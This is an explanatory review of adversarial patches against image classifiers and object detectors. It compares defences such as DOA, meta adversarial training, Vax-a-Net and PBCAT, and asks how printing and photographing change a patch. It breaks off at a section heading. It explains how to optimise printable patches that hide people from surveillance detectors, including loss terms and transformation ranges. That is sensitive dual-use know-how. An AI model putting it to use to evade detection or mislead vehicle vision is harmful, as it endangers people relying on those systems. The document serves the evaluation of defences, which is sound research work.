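# Printed and Photographed Patches Against Adversarially Trained Detectors and Classifiers

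## What does it mean to test a patch-trained model with printed patches?

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image or scene whose content has been optimised to make a computer-vision model fail. Physical patches are usually stickers or sheets of card with a garish pattern that an attacker puts where a camera will see them. Because the camera captures the pattern, the attacker does not have to break into the computer running the model or alter any image files. The usual targets are models that read traffic signs, recognise faces or detect people in surveillance footage.

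Patch adversarial training is a defence in which developers train a model on images containing patches that are optimised against it as training proceeds. Researchers mostly test the trained model digitally, using software to paste or render a patch into an image before the model processes it. A printed test takes more work because someone has to print the pattern, place or wear it in a real scene, and record the scene with a camera. How much researchers can learn from a printed test depends on what the model outputs, how the attacker made the pattern, and how they count failures.

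### What a patch does to a classifier and to a detector

An image classifier scores a whole image for each category on a fixed list and gives the image one label, the category with the highest score. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and a standard classifier called VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and photographed it again, VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

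Their explanation is that a classifier has to pick the most salient item in the frame, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) similarly argues that because the classifier gives each image a single class, an attacker can override everything else by inserting a patch that it classifies as "toaster" with very high confidence, whether or not the patch looks like a toaster to a person.

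An object detector has a harder job than a classifier because it must draw a box around each object it finds and label each box. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) attacked YOLOv2, a detector that divides the image into a grid and makes five predictions in every cell. Each prediction consists of a box position, a width and height, an "objectness" score (the probability that the box contains an object) and a score for each class. A patch can therefore cause three kinds of error in a detector.

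A patch can hide an object from a detector. Thys and colleagues optimised a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres, to be held in front of the body, to lower the highest objectness score in the image. In a digital test on photographs of pedestrians, the patch reduced recall (the share of people the detector finds) to 26.46%. Recall without a patch was 100% because they used the detector's own boxes on the clean images as the ground truth. A patch of random noise reduced recall to 87.14%, so covering part of a person accounts for only a small part of the loss.

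A patch can also change the predicted label. When Thys and colleagues minimised the class score together with objectness, one patch resembled a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class scored higher than "person".

Finally, a patch can make a detector report an object that does not exist. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) made such patches for ten everyday categories, including bottles, cats and suitcases. They give the example of a self-driving car that detects a patch on the road as another car and brakes or swerves unnecessarily.

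An adversarial texture works like an adversarial patch but covers most of an object's surface. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such attacks on person detectors, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, whose patterns an attacker can print on cloth and make into clothing. A model that has only seen small square patches in training may have no resistance to a full outfit.

### Training against the worst case

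Adversarial training has a compact mathematical form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, chosen from the allowed set $S$. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation in $S$ that raises the loss most while the model is held fixed. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the model to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer approximates the attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps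 that each raise the loss and moves the perturbation back into $S$ whenever a step leaves it. The trainer then updates the model on the altered image and moves on to the next one.

The choice of $S$ determines which changes to the image the model is trained to resist. In l-infinity adversarial training, which uses no patches, every pixel may change, but only by a small amount $\varepsilon$. A common value is 4/255, or four brightness steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which a person will hardly notice.

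Patch adversarial training reverses this arrangement. The attacker may change only a small region, but may change it a lot. Li and colleagues write the version for detectors with a mask $M$, a grid of ones inside the patch and zeros everywhere else:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_p \odot M\|_\infty \le \beta} L_d\big(f_\theta(x + \delta_p \odot M),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the mask removes the perturbation $\delta_p$ outside the patch. $L_d$ is the detector's loss, and $\beta$ limits how much each pixel value inside the patch can change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the attacker can set any colour, which amounts to replacing that part of the image. A smaller $\beta$ makes the attacker weaker. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained with a $\beta$ of 64/255, about a quarter of the range.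 Some methods place the patch at random, and others search for a damaging location.

Mądry and colleagues stress that a model with a small loss on this objective is safe against every attack in $S$. That guarantee doesn't cover stickers, which fall far outside the l-infinity set. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested l-infinity-trained face classifiers against adversarial eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the pixels. Even the best variant's accuracy fell below 40% under strong attacks. The same family of models did much better against the small, image-wide perturbations they had trained on, so Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to the mismatch between the two threats.

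A similar caution applies to patch training. Its set $S$ contains squares of pixels that software has placed in an image file. The formula doesn't include ink, paper, cloth folds or camera sensors unless the trainer simulates them.

### Optimising a pattern for the camera

An attacker who means to print a patch faces a problem the formulas above leave out. The camera will see the pattern from some unknown angle and distance, in unknown light, and a pattern tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels often stops working after a slight rotation. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker optimises the pattern for its average effect over many random changes. Brown and colleagues adapted the method to patches:

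$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ applies a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch $p$ and pastes the result into image $x$ at location $l$. (Here $L$ is the range of locations, not the loss.) The attacker seeks the patch $\hat p$ that makes the target label $\hat y$ most probable on average over training images, transformations and locations. The program approximates this average by sampling. At each step it draws a few random combinations of image, transformation and location, adjusts the patch's pixels to make the target label more probable on them, and repeats with new draws.

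The attacker chooses the range of transformations, and the choices vary widely. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees each way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. Braunegg and colleagues allowed a full turn and let the patch cover 5 to 50% of the image. Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally needs a larger change to withstand more transformations. They also concede that specifying the true distribution of physical conditions would require a perfect model of the physics, so the attacker optimises over an approximation and hopes it is close enough.

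Two further terms usually enter the optimisation, and both come from Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, which is also where the eyeglass frames originate. Total variation measures roughness. Take a pattern $p$ with pixels $p_{i,j}$, and let $v_{i,j}$ be the difference in value between a pixel and the one below it, and $h_{i,j}$ the difference between that pixel and the one to its right. Then

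$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{v_{i,j}^2 + h_{i,j}^2}$$

and the sum is low when neighbouring pixels are alike. Cameras do not reliably record extreme jumps between adjacent pixels, so a pattern that relies on such jumps is likely to lose its effect in a photograph. Keeping total variation low steers the optimiser towards smooth blobs of colour.

The non-printability score deals with ink. A printer can reproduce only some of the colours a screen can show. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it to learn which colours came out, and boiled the result down to 30 representative ones. For each pixel of the pattern they then multiplied together its distances to all the printable colours. The product is zero if the pixel matches any one of them. Thys and colleagues use a simpler form, the distance to the nearest printable colour, summed over the patch:

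$$NPS(p) = \sum_{p_{i,j}} \min_{c \in C} |p_{i,j} - c|$$

where $C$ is the set of printable colours. They add both terms, suitably weighted, to the objectness score and minimise the total. These terms shape the pattern before anyone prints it. A low non-printability score means that the colours ought to come out roughly right, and whether the attack then works is a separate matter that only a camera can settle.

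### Three meanings of "physical"

Papers on patches use the word "physical" for at least three different things.

Sometimes "printed" means only that the patch could be printed. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) motivates its defence by noting that patches are easy to print and apply in the real world, but it reports robustness on CIFAR10 and GTSRB, two standard sets of image files.

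In other papers it means a digital simulation. Wu and colleagues are unusually open about this. They simulate stickers on digital images, set aside printability and changes of viewpoint, and say they will use "physical" and "physically realizable" interchangeably. Li and colleagues simulate their two clothing attacks more realistically, by rendering a three-dimensional figure in the adversarial outfit and placing it over photographs of real backgrounds. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) goes further and inserts a patch into a three-dimensional reconstruction of a particular place. In seven scenes with matching real captures, it reports that its attack success rates agreed with the physical ones at 99.30%, against 93.54% for the usual method of warping a flat patch and pasting it in.

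The third meaning is the literal one, in which someone prints the pattern and records it with a camera. Some of these tests are more controlled than others. Sharif and colleagues photographed three people wearing printed frames at a fixed distance, in a room without exterior windows. Braunegg and colleagues gave 60 printed patches to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 phone photographs in public places, choosing their own angles and lighting. Neither group tested an adversarially trained model, but Li and colleagues ran their patch-trained detector on four videos of people in real adversarial clothing and report that it found the wearers in most frames.

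Only this third kind counts as a printed test here. The digital-to-physical gap is the difference between an attack's effect in a digital test and in a printed one. Both Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues argue that defenders can do without printed tests because printing and photographing weaken an attack, so a model that withstands the digital version should do at least as well against the printed one. This argument is plausible, and it is the main reason printed tests of defended models are so scarce. But it assumes that the digital test already includes the strongest form of the attack, and that the defended model performs as well on camera footage as on its benchmark images. The fact that printing weakens the patch does not prove the second assumption.

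### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the attack achieves its aim, so the aim has to be explicit. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a baseball with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it an espresso, and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labeled it an espresso in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31 and classified it correctly in 10. The ASR is 59% if the aim was an espresso label and 90% if it was any wrong label.

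The usual measure for detectors is average precision (AP), where higher is better. A detector gives every box a confidence score, and the user ignores boxes below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but tends to lower precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. AP summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve. AP50 counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

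A made-up example shows how much these numbers can differ. Suppose a person holds a printed patch in ten photographs, and a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 finds the person in six. In three of the other four, it draws a correct box with confidence below 0.5, and in the last it draws no box. It reports no false boxes. In ten matching photographs without the patch, the detector finds the person in eight. The person stands far away in the two it misses, which match two of the four it missed with the patch.

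| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at threshold 0.5 | 6 of 10 photographs | 60% |
| ASR over all photographs | 4 misses in 10 | 40% |
| ASR where the detector succeeds without the patch | 2 misses in 8 | 25% |
| AP50 | 9 correct boxes for 10 people, none false | 90% |

All four figures are correct for the same ten photographs with the patch. The detection rate and the plain ASR add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other. AP50 fully counts the three low-confidence boxes, which a surveillance system with its alarm threshold at 0.5 would ignore. Subtracting a digital AP50 from a printed detection rate therefore doesn't measure the digital-to-physical gap. The third row shows why a printed test also needs photographs without the patch. Without them, the test would attribute to the patch misses that would have happened anyway.

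### Whose weaknesses the pattern exploits

In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the patch on a model other than the defended one, usually the same network before its defensive training. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the patch on the defended model itself, using the model's gradients to find pixel changes that raise its loss.

The difference is large because patterns often do not transfer from one model to another, even when neither has any defence. In digital tests by Braunegg and colleagues, patches made for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, produced the intended false object in 50% of cases on that detector and in 4% on another called SSD. Thys and colleagues also report that their YOLOv2 patches transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN. So if a patch-trained Faster R-CNN detects a person holding a YOLOv2 patch, the training may not be the reason, because an ordinary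 Faster R-CNN might well have detected the person too. A non-adaptive test should at least show that the undefended model fails on the same photographs. Even then, it shows only that old patterns no longer work, and an attacker who knows about the defence will make new ones.

An adaptive attack takes some computing time in a digital test. In a printed test, experimenters must also optimise a new pattern for each defended model, print it or have it sewn, and film again, so they may be tempted to reuse existing patches and garments. Li and colleagues used videos from the AdvTexture and AdvCaT research teams, who had made the clothes for their own earlier experiments.

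It is therefore unclear whether a patch-trained model that scores well against pasted patches will also do well against printed and filmed ones. It is also unclear whether an attacker can make the attack work again by optimising a new pattern against the defended model and printing it.

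## How are classifiers and detectors trained against patches?

Ideally, patch adversarial training would find a new worst-case patch every time the model's parameters change. This is too slow, because finding one strong patch takes many passes through the network and training runs for thousands of steps. Every training method therefore uses a shortcut to choose the patch's position and content, and the shortcut determines how much physical variation the model is trained on.

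### Searching for the worst position

Eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers cover part of the image, and an attacker has to keep that part small to avoid suspicion. Wu and colleagues based their training method, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), on this observation. DOA trains a classifier on images that contain one rectangle of fixed size, which the attack can place anywhere and fill with almost any pattern. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attack, so the trainer doesn't have to guess which label a real attacker would want.

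Ideally, the program would run PGD at every possible position and keep the most damaging result. DOA saves time by choosing the position first and the pattern second. For each training image, the program goes through these steps:

1. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the image and records the loss at each position. On face images of 224 by 224 pixels it moves five pixels at a time, which comes to roughly 2,000 positions.
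2. It fixes the rectangle where the loss was highest and runs PGD on the pixels inside, for between 7 and 50 steps. Each pixel can change by up to half the brightness range.
3. It updates the classifier on the altered image, using the correct label.

The grey search needs one pass through the network for every position, so Wu and colleagues also offer a faster version. The program first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the loss. It then scores each candidate rectangle $R$ by

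$$s(R) = \sum_{i \in R} (\nabla L_i)^2$$

where $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. It tries the grey rectangle only at the highest-scoring positions, 30 of them for faces and 10 for traffic signs.

Both versions assume that an optimised patch does the most harm in the same place as a blank rectangle. The assumption seems good enough in digital tests. Wu and colleagues pasted simulated stickers onto 40 images of stop signs and ran 1,000 attack steps. The undefended classifier then recognised 25% of the signs and the best l-infinity-trained one 42.5%, while DOA recognised 90.5% with the full search and 84% with the fast one. DOA also lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic signs, from 98.7% to 92.5% with the full search and 95.8% with the fast one.

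Robustness also depends on the size of the training rectangle. Wu and colleagues trained a face classifier on rectangles that covered about 10% of the image. Its accuracy was 97% against adversarial patches covering 15% of the image, 81% at 20%, and 24% at 25%. A printed patch takes up more of the frame as the camera gets closer, so a classifier trained on only one patch size may fail at short range. DOA varies the rectangle's position but not its size or angle.

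Rao and colleagues optimize the patch's position and content together. They start with an 8 by 8 pixel patch of random colours at a random place in a 32 by 32 image, outside the central 10 by 10 pixels so that the patch doesn't hide the object. At each of 25 iterations, they adjust the colours of every patch pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss. They then try shifting the whole patch by two pixels, either in all four directions or in one random direction, and keep the shift that raises the loss most, or leave the patch in place if no shift raises it. Half of every training batch is clean images, and test error on clean images did not rise.

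This attack makes a separate patch for every image. Someone with a printed sticker can't do that, so in this respect the training attack is stronger than a real one. Rao and colleagues measured the share of test images that a classifier got wrong under their strongest attack:

| Training | CIFAR10 (everyday objects) | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 100% | 98.8% |
| Patches of random colours | 99.9% | 79.9% |
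| Optimised patches at random positions | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Optimised patches with full position search | 45.1% | 10.6% |

The second row shows that just covering part of the image during training does little to protect the model. It needs to train on patches designed to fool it.

It is less clear that searching for the patch's position helps, because trying more positions takes more computation. When Rao and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 50 forward passes per image, random positions did better than the full search on CIFAR10, with 35.7% error against 56.5%. On traffic signs, the less computationally demanding one-direction search did best. A trainer with limited time may gain more by using it to optimize the patch's content.

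The scores also depend heavily on the strength of the test attack. The CIFAR10 model trained on random positions misclassified 16.4% of images under a 10-step attack and 57.2% under a 1,000-step attack. A low error rate under a short attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

### Keeping a collection of patches

A printed patch stays the same from one video frame to the next, so it has to work on many images. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) train against these "universal" patches in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*. Universal patches take more computation to make because the attacker has to optimise for the average over many images, and the best pattern changes as the model learns. Some earlier training methods used a fixed set of patterns made in advance, which a model can memorise. Others updated a single pattern one small step at a time.

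Meta adversarial training keeps a large collection of patches and improves them while the model trains. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, the collection holds 1,000 patches. Each starts as a shrunken training image and has its own target class and step size, which stops the patches from all converging on the same weakness. For each training image, the program draws five patches from the collection, pastes each at a random position and keeps the one that causes the highest loss. It improves that patch with five gradient steps and trains the model on the result. Finally it updates the stored copy:

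$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi$$

Here $\Xi$ is the stored patch, $\xi$ is the improved one and $\sigma$ is 0.25, so the stored patch moves a quarter of the way towards the improved one. The improved patch fits one image too closely, and moving only part of the way lets the stored patch accumulate changes from many images. The next time the program draws this patch, it starts from a strong pattern and needs only a few steps. Training took about two days on one graphics processor, an hour longer than adversarial training that starts each patch from scratch. Standard training took 11 hours.

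Metzen and colleagues tested with patches that covered about 14% of the image and counted only the worst result from four attacks. Their model classified 53% of images correctly, compared with 6% for a model trained on patches made from scratch and 2% for an undefended model. It was also slightly more accurate than the undefended model on clean images.

A weak test can make a model look more robust than it is. One comparison model, trained against a single, continually updated patch, scored 41% when the attack started from random noise but 9% when it started from a piece of a real photograph.

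The method also works on a detector. Metzen and colleagues trained YOLOv3, a later version of the YOLOv2 detector, to find traffic lights, and attacked it with a patch that covered only 0.45% of the image, away from the lights. The patch cut the undefended detector's mean average precision (mAP, the AP averaged over object classes) from 0.41 to 0.09, mostly by making it detect traffic lights that weren't there. With the best version of their method, the detector still scored 0.41 on clean images, and it scored 0.38 under attack.

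They conclude that physical attacks will become considerably harder against models trained this way, again assuming that a printed patch is weaker than a digital one. But their training patches vary only in position, so the model is never trained on rotated or badly lit ones.

### Training a network to make the patches

Standard methods take several minutes to optimise a robust patch, according to Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020). To avoid this delay, their *Vax-a-Net* trains a generator, a neural network that produces a patch in less than a second, alongside the classifier. The method adapts generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make realistic images while another network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Vax-a-Net puts the classifier in the discriminator's place, and its goal is a classifier that the generator can no longer fool,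 rather than the usual goal of a good generator.

The generator takes a list of random numbers $z$ and a target class $c$, and outputs a patch $G(z,c)$ of 64 by 64 pixels. The program cuts the patch into a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to cover between 1% and 25% of the image, and pastes it anywhere in the image. At first the classifier stays frozen while the generator learns to attack it, until about 80% of its patches succeed. After that, the two networks take turns to learn on every batch. The classifier's loss is

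$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\big[J(f(x'),\,y) + J(f(x),\,y) + 2\,J(f(w),\,c)\big]$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $J$ is the standard classification loss, $x$ is a clean image, and $x' = A(G(z,c),x,l,t)$ is the same image after Brown and colleagues' operator $A$ has pasted in the generated patch. The first term rewards the correct label $y$ when there is a patch, and the second rewards it when there isn't. The third term uses real photographs $w$ of the target class. Without it, the classifier could resist "toaster" patches by never answering "toaster", even when it saw a real one. Gittings and colleagues give this term twice the weight of the others.

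They started from classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, so the defensive training took only two to three hours on one graphics processor. They then made new patches with two existing attack methods that the generator had not copied. When patches optimised on the defended VGG19 classifier covered 10% of the image, it classified 41.0% of images correctly, compared with 4.1% for the undefended one. It gave the attacker's chosen label for 5.3% of images, down from 91.0%.

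More than half of the images therefore got a wrong label that the attacker hadn't chosen. Some of those errors are unrelated to the patch, since VGG19 mislabels about 31% of clean images. Gittings and colleagues also photographed a printed patch in front of the defended classifier, which few teams have done.

In 2021 the same team, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, extended the method to the common detectors Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*. The attack is meant to make the detector detect an object that isn't there, as in Braunegg and colleagues' photographs. The generator learns to imitate all 80 classes of COCO, a standard set of photographs with labelled objects. During training, the patch covers between 5% and 25% of the image, at a random position and rotated by up to 20 degrees either way.

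This version also takes printing into account. The loss for the patch is

$$L_G = L\big(A(p,x,l,t),\, C(l,t)\big) + \mathrm{Print}(p) + TV(p)$$

where $p$ is the patch, $L$ is the detector's ordinary loss, and $C$ supplies the false box and label that the attacker wants the detector to report. $\mathrm{Print}$ is the non-printability score and $TV$ the total variation. The detector therefore trains on patches whose colours a printer could plausibly reproduce. But the program never shifts those colours the way a printer or camera would, so the detector sees printable patches without seeing printed ones.

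On clean images, the defended detectors stayed within about one point of their original mAP. Gittings and colleagues then tested the defended Faster R-CNN with patches they had optimised on the undefended version. These patches cut the undefended detector's mAP to 3.9, while the defended one still reached 33.1. With a random-noise patch, which covers the same area without attacking the detector, the defended detector scored 36.4, so the training had removed most of the adversarial effect.

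A second set of patches was also made using the undefended detector, but with a method that produces more natural-looking textures. The defended detector scored only 9.7 against these. Gittings and colleagues suggest that the generator never produced anything similar enough for the detector to learn from. Patches optimised on the defended detectors were even more damaging in most cases.

### PBCAT: small patches and whole-image noise

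Training against patches takes even more computation for detectors, because one photograph can contain many objects, each of which may carry a patch. Li and colleagues estimate that extending DOA to detectors would take $n \times (t+k)$ passes per training step, where $n$ is the number of objects, $t$ the number of positions tried and $k$ the number of PGD steps. With five people in the photograph, 30 positions and 50 PGD steps, that is 400 passes. PBCAT (Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training) needs one pass per step.

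First, the program places a square patch at random inside the box around an object, with positions near the centre more likely. Each box has a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so the detector also keeps learning from clean objects. The random position prevents a form of cheating: if the patch always sat at the same point in the box, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch. The side of the square is

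$$s = \lambda\sqrt{w^2 + h^2}$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the box and $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{2}/5$, or about 0.28. A person whose box measures 100 by 240 pixels would get a patch about 74 pixels wide, which is some 23% of the box.

Second, the program divides the square into an 8-by-8 grid of smaller squares and keeps the 32 where the gradient is largest on average, because changes to the image there affect the loss most. In the example, the attack now covers about 11% of the box, in scattered pieces.

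Third, it adds faint noise $\delta_g$ to the whole image, as in l-infinity training. The complete change to the image is

$$\delta = \mathrm{Apply}(\delta_p \odot M,\, x) + \delta_g$$

where the mask $M$ keeps only the selected squares of the patch perturbation $\delta_p$, and $\mathrm{Apply}$ puts them in place on image $x$. The limit of 64/255 applies inside the selected squares, so they tint the surface rather than replace it as a sticker would. The noise can change each pixel by up to 4/255.

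Li and colleagues added the noise because they wanted the detector to resist clothing that covers most of the body, and enlarging the patch didn't work. When they doubled the patch's side length in a version with 16 sub-patches, AP50 against AdvTexture clothing fell from 50.8 to 24.6. They guess that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from. Faint noise covers the whole person but leaves them recognisable.

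Ordinary adversarial training uses several backward passes to build the attack and another to update the model. Finally, to save time, PBCAT uses a technique called FreeAT, which gets the gradients for both the image and the model's parameters from each backward pass. It repeats every batch eight times, so the attack grows stronger while the model learns, and goes through the dataset one-eighth as often to limit total training time. The patch changes by 8/255 per step, so eight steps can take a pixel from no change to the 64/255 limit. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for l-infinity training.

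### PBCAT's digital results

Li and colleagues trained on COCO and then tested how well the detector found people under three digital attacks, each optimised directly on that detector. For AdvPatch, the patch attack by Thys and colleagues, they pasted the patch onto photographs from the Inria pedestrian dataset. For the two clothing attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, they optimised the outfits on 376 background scenes and then rendered a person wearing them in 130 others. The table gives AP50 and includes three versions of PBCAT that add its parts one at a time.

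| Training of Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| l-infinity adversarial training | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT with square patches alone | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| PBCAT with square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

Li and colleagues report two figures for the full method against AdvTexture: 60.2 in the main comparison and 63.3 in the ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. They don't explain the difference, but both figures are about twice the l-infinity result. On clean Inria photographs, AP50 was only slightly lower for PBCAT (95.4) than for the undefended detector (96.2).

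The most surprising result is in the third row, where training on square patches alone left the detector slightly worse against AdvPatch than no defence, and almost useless against clothing. This version is the closest to plain patch adversarial training, so the full method's success doesn't show that patch training by itself protects a detector. It is also the only stand-in for earlier patch-training methods in these results. Li and colleagues left those methods out because they consider them designed for classifiers, although Metzen and colleagues had already used theirs on a traffic-light detector.

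Adding the noise helped greatly against AdvPatch. Against clothing, however, training with square patches and noise did worse than l-infinity training, which uses noise alone. PBCAT outperforms l-infinity training on clothing only when it also selects sub-patches by gradient. Keeping a random half of the sub-patches gave only 14.2 against AdvTexture, so the selection rule matters as well as the division into sub-patches.

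The result is quite sensitive to the fraction of sub-patches kept. Keeping 70% instead of 50% cut AP50 against AdvTexture to 19.0, and keeping 30% cut it to 43.7. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same three attacks they used for their main results. If they chose the settings by those scores, the main results may be somewhat inflated, and a clothing attack not used to choose them would be a fairer test.

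Part of the protection also comes from starting with a backbone, the part of a detector that extracts image features, already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The l-infinity and PBCAT detectors both started this way. Another l-infinity method without such a backbone scored 1.4 against AdvTexture, compared with 30.5 for the l-infinity detector that had one. Li and colleagues left out YOLO detectors, which many patch attacks target, because no comparable backbones existed for them.

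PBCAT's benefit on other detectors varied by model and by attack. On FCOS, which predicts boxes in one stage, PBCAT raised AP50 from 0.0 to 55.1 against AdvTexture but only from 53.9 to 58.0 against AdvPatch. On DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, AP50 rose from 2.4 to 56.3 against AdvPatch but reached only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

### Learning patches as an extra class

Some detectors are trained on patches but not adversarially trained in the usual sense. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, added a "patch" class to YOLOv2, so that their detector, Ad-YOLO, reports the patch as an object alongside the person holding it. They used an adversarial process to build a set of patches from the Inria photographs, then trained the detector on these patches and ordinary images. They report an AP of 80.31% for people under patch attacks when the attacker has full access to the model,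 compared with 33.93% for the ordinary YOLOv2. They also report a loss of 0.70% mAP on a standard benchmark.

Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise patches as a separate class, using patches they had made in advance. Gittings and colleagues argue that this is "not true adversarial training", because the attack doesn't change as the model learns. The detector learns what those particular patches look like, so an attacker can look for a pattern that hides the person and isn't detected as a patch.

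Li and colleagues tested this weakness by rebuilding Ad-YOLO on Faster R-CNN and optimising new attacks against it. The rebuilt detector's AP50 was 39.0 under AdvPatch, barely above the undefended detector's 37.3, and below 1 against both kinds of clothing. The change of base detector may explain some of the gap from Ji and colleagues' 80.31%, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, Li and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that training on a fixed set of patches will protect a detector against new ones.

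### Which physical changes appear in training

Adversarial training can fail when it leaves out a variation that the attacker can use. Rao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on patches that always sat in the same place near the top left corner. Its error rate was 3.0% when the test patch stayed there and 93.9% when the attack could move the patch around the border. Training with randomly placed patches reduced the error rate against the moving patch to 16.4%.

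Nobody has run the matching experiment for brightness, colour or blur with these six methods, so it is unclear whether leaving them out does similar harm. Attackers such as Thys and colleagues plan for some of these changes, but the defenders' programs simulate much less. The table lists the changes each method makes to the patch itself during training.

| Method | Position | Scale | Rotation | Brightness | Colour shift | Blur |
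|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | Worst position found by search | Fixed | No | No | No | No |
| Rao and colleagues | Random start, then search | Fixed | No | No | No | No |
| Meta adversarial training | Random | Fixed | No | No | No | No |
| Vax-a-Net | Random | 1–25% of image | Up to 45° | No | No | No |
| Vax-a-Net for detectors | Random | 5–25% of image | Up to 20° | No | No | No |
| PBCAT | Random within each box | Follows the box | No | No | No | No |

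## What do printing and photographing do to a patch?

Printing and photographing a patch change its brightness, colour and sharpness before a detector receives the image, and none of the six training methods varies these properties. The pattern is distorted when a printer turns the file into ink on paper or cloth, when light reflects off the surface, when a lens and sensor record the reflection, and when software compresses the photograph and shrinks it to the detector's input size.

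### From the file to the photograph

Printing changes a patch's colours because the file stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue light, which a printer has to imitate with ink. The non-printability score keeps a pattern close to a list of printable colours, but the list comes from one printer, one paper and one camera, and may be wrong for others.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how printing and photographing change a patch, using an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. They pasted three patches into images with software, then printed the same patches and photographed them with a stereo camera, a phone and a dashboard camera. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between the two versions. This figure overstates the change because it counts a pixel as different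 if its value changes at all. When they photographed a motionless scene every 30 seconds in constant light, 78.26% of the pixels still differed from one photograph to the next.

The size of the changes is more informative. The largest change in any pixel averaged 221 brightness steps (out of 255) between the pasted and printed patches, compared with 75 from ordinary camera noise between photographs of the motionless scene. Biton and colleagues attribute the difference to printing, but every printed patch was also photographed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of printing from that of the camera.

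The material also matters, because paper on a board stays flat while cloth folds, stretches and hides parts of the pattern. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) tried to prepare a patch for this by smoothly warping it with thin-plate splines during optimisation. (They are a different team from the one that developed DOA.) This patch did worse than the ordinary one on posters and shirts, and also in digital tests. They think the extra distortion made the optimisation harder, so simulating more effects doesn't necessarily produce a better patch.

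Light brightens or darkens all the colours, and it can also produce glare or a shadow across half the pattern. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert, where the sun caused glare and dust from the wheels distorted the patch's colours.

Turning a flat patch away from the camera by an angle $\theta$ shrinks its apparent width to about $\cos\theta$ times the original. At 45 degrees it looks 71% as wide, and at 60 degrees half as wide. The random rotations that most attackers simulate only tilt the patch within the picture, like a crooked painting on a wall, and don't change its width.

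Poor focus and movement blur neighbouring colours together, and the sensor adds random noise. The camera's software then adjusts the colours, sharpens edges and compresses the file, which discards some fine detail.

### Which of these steps attackers simulate

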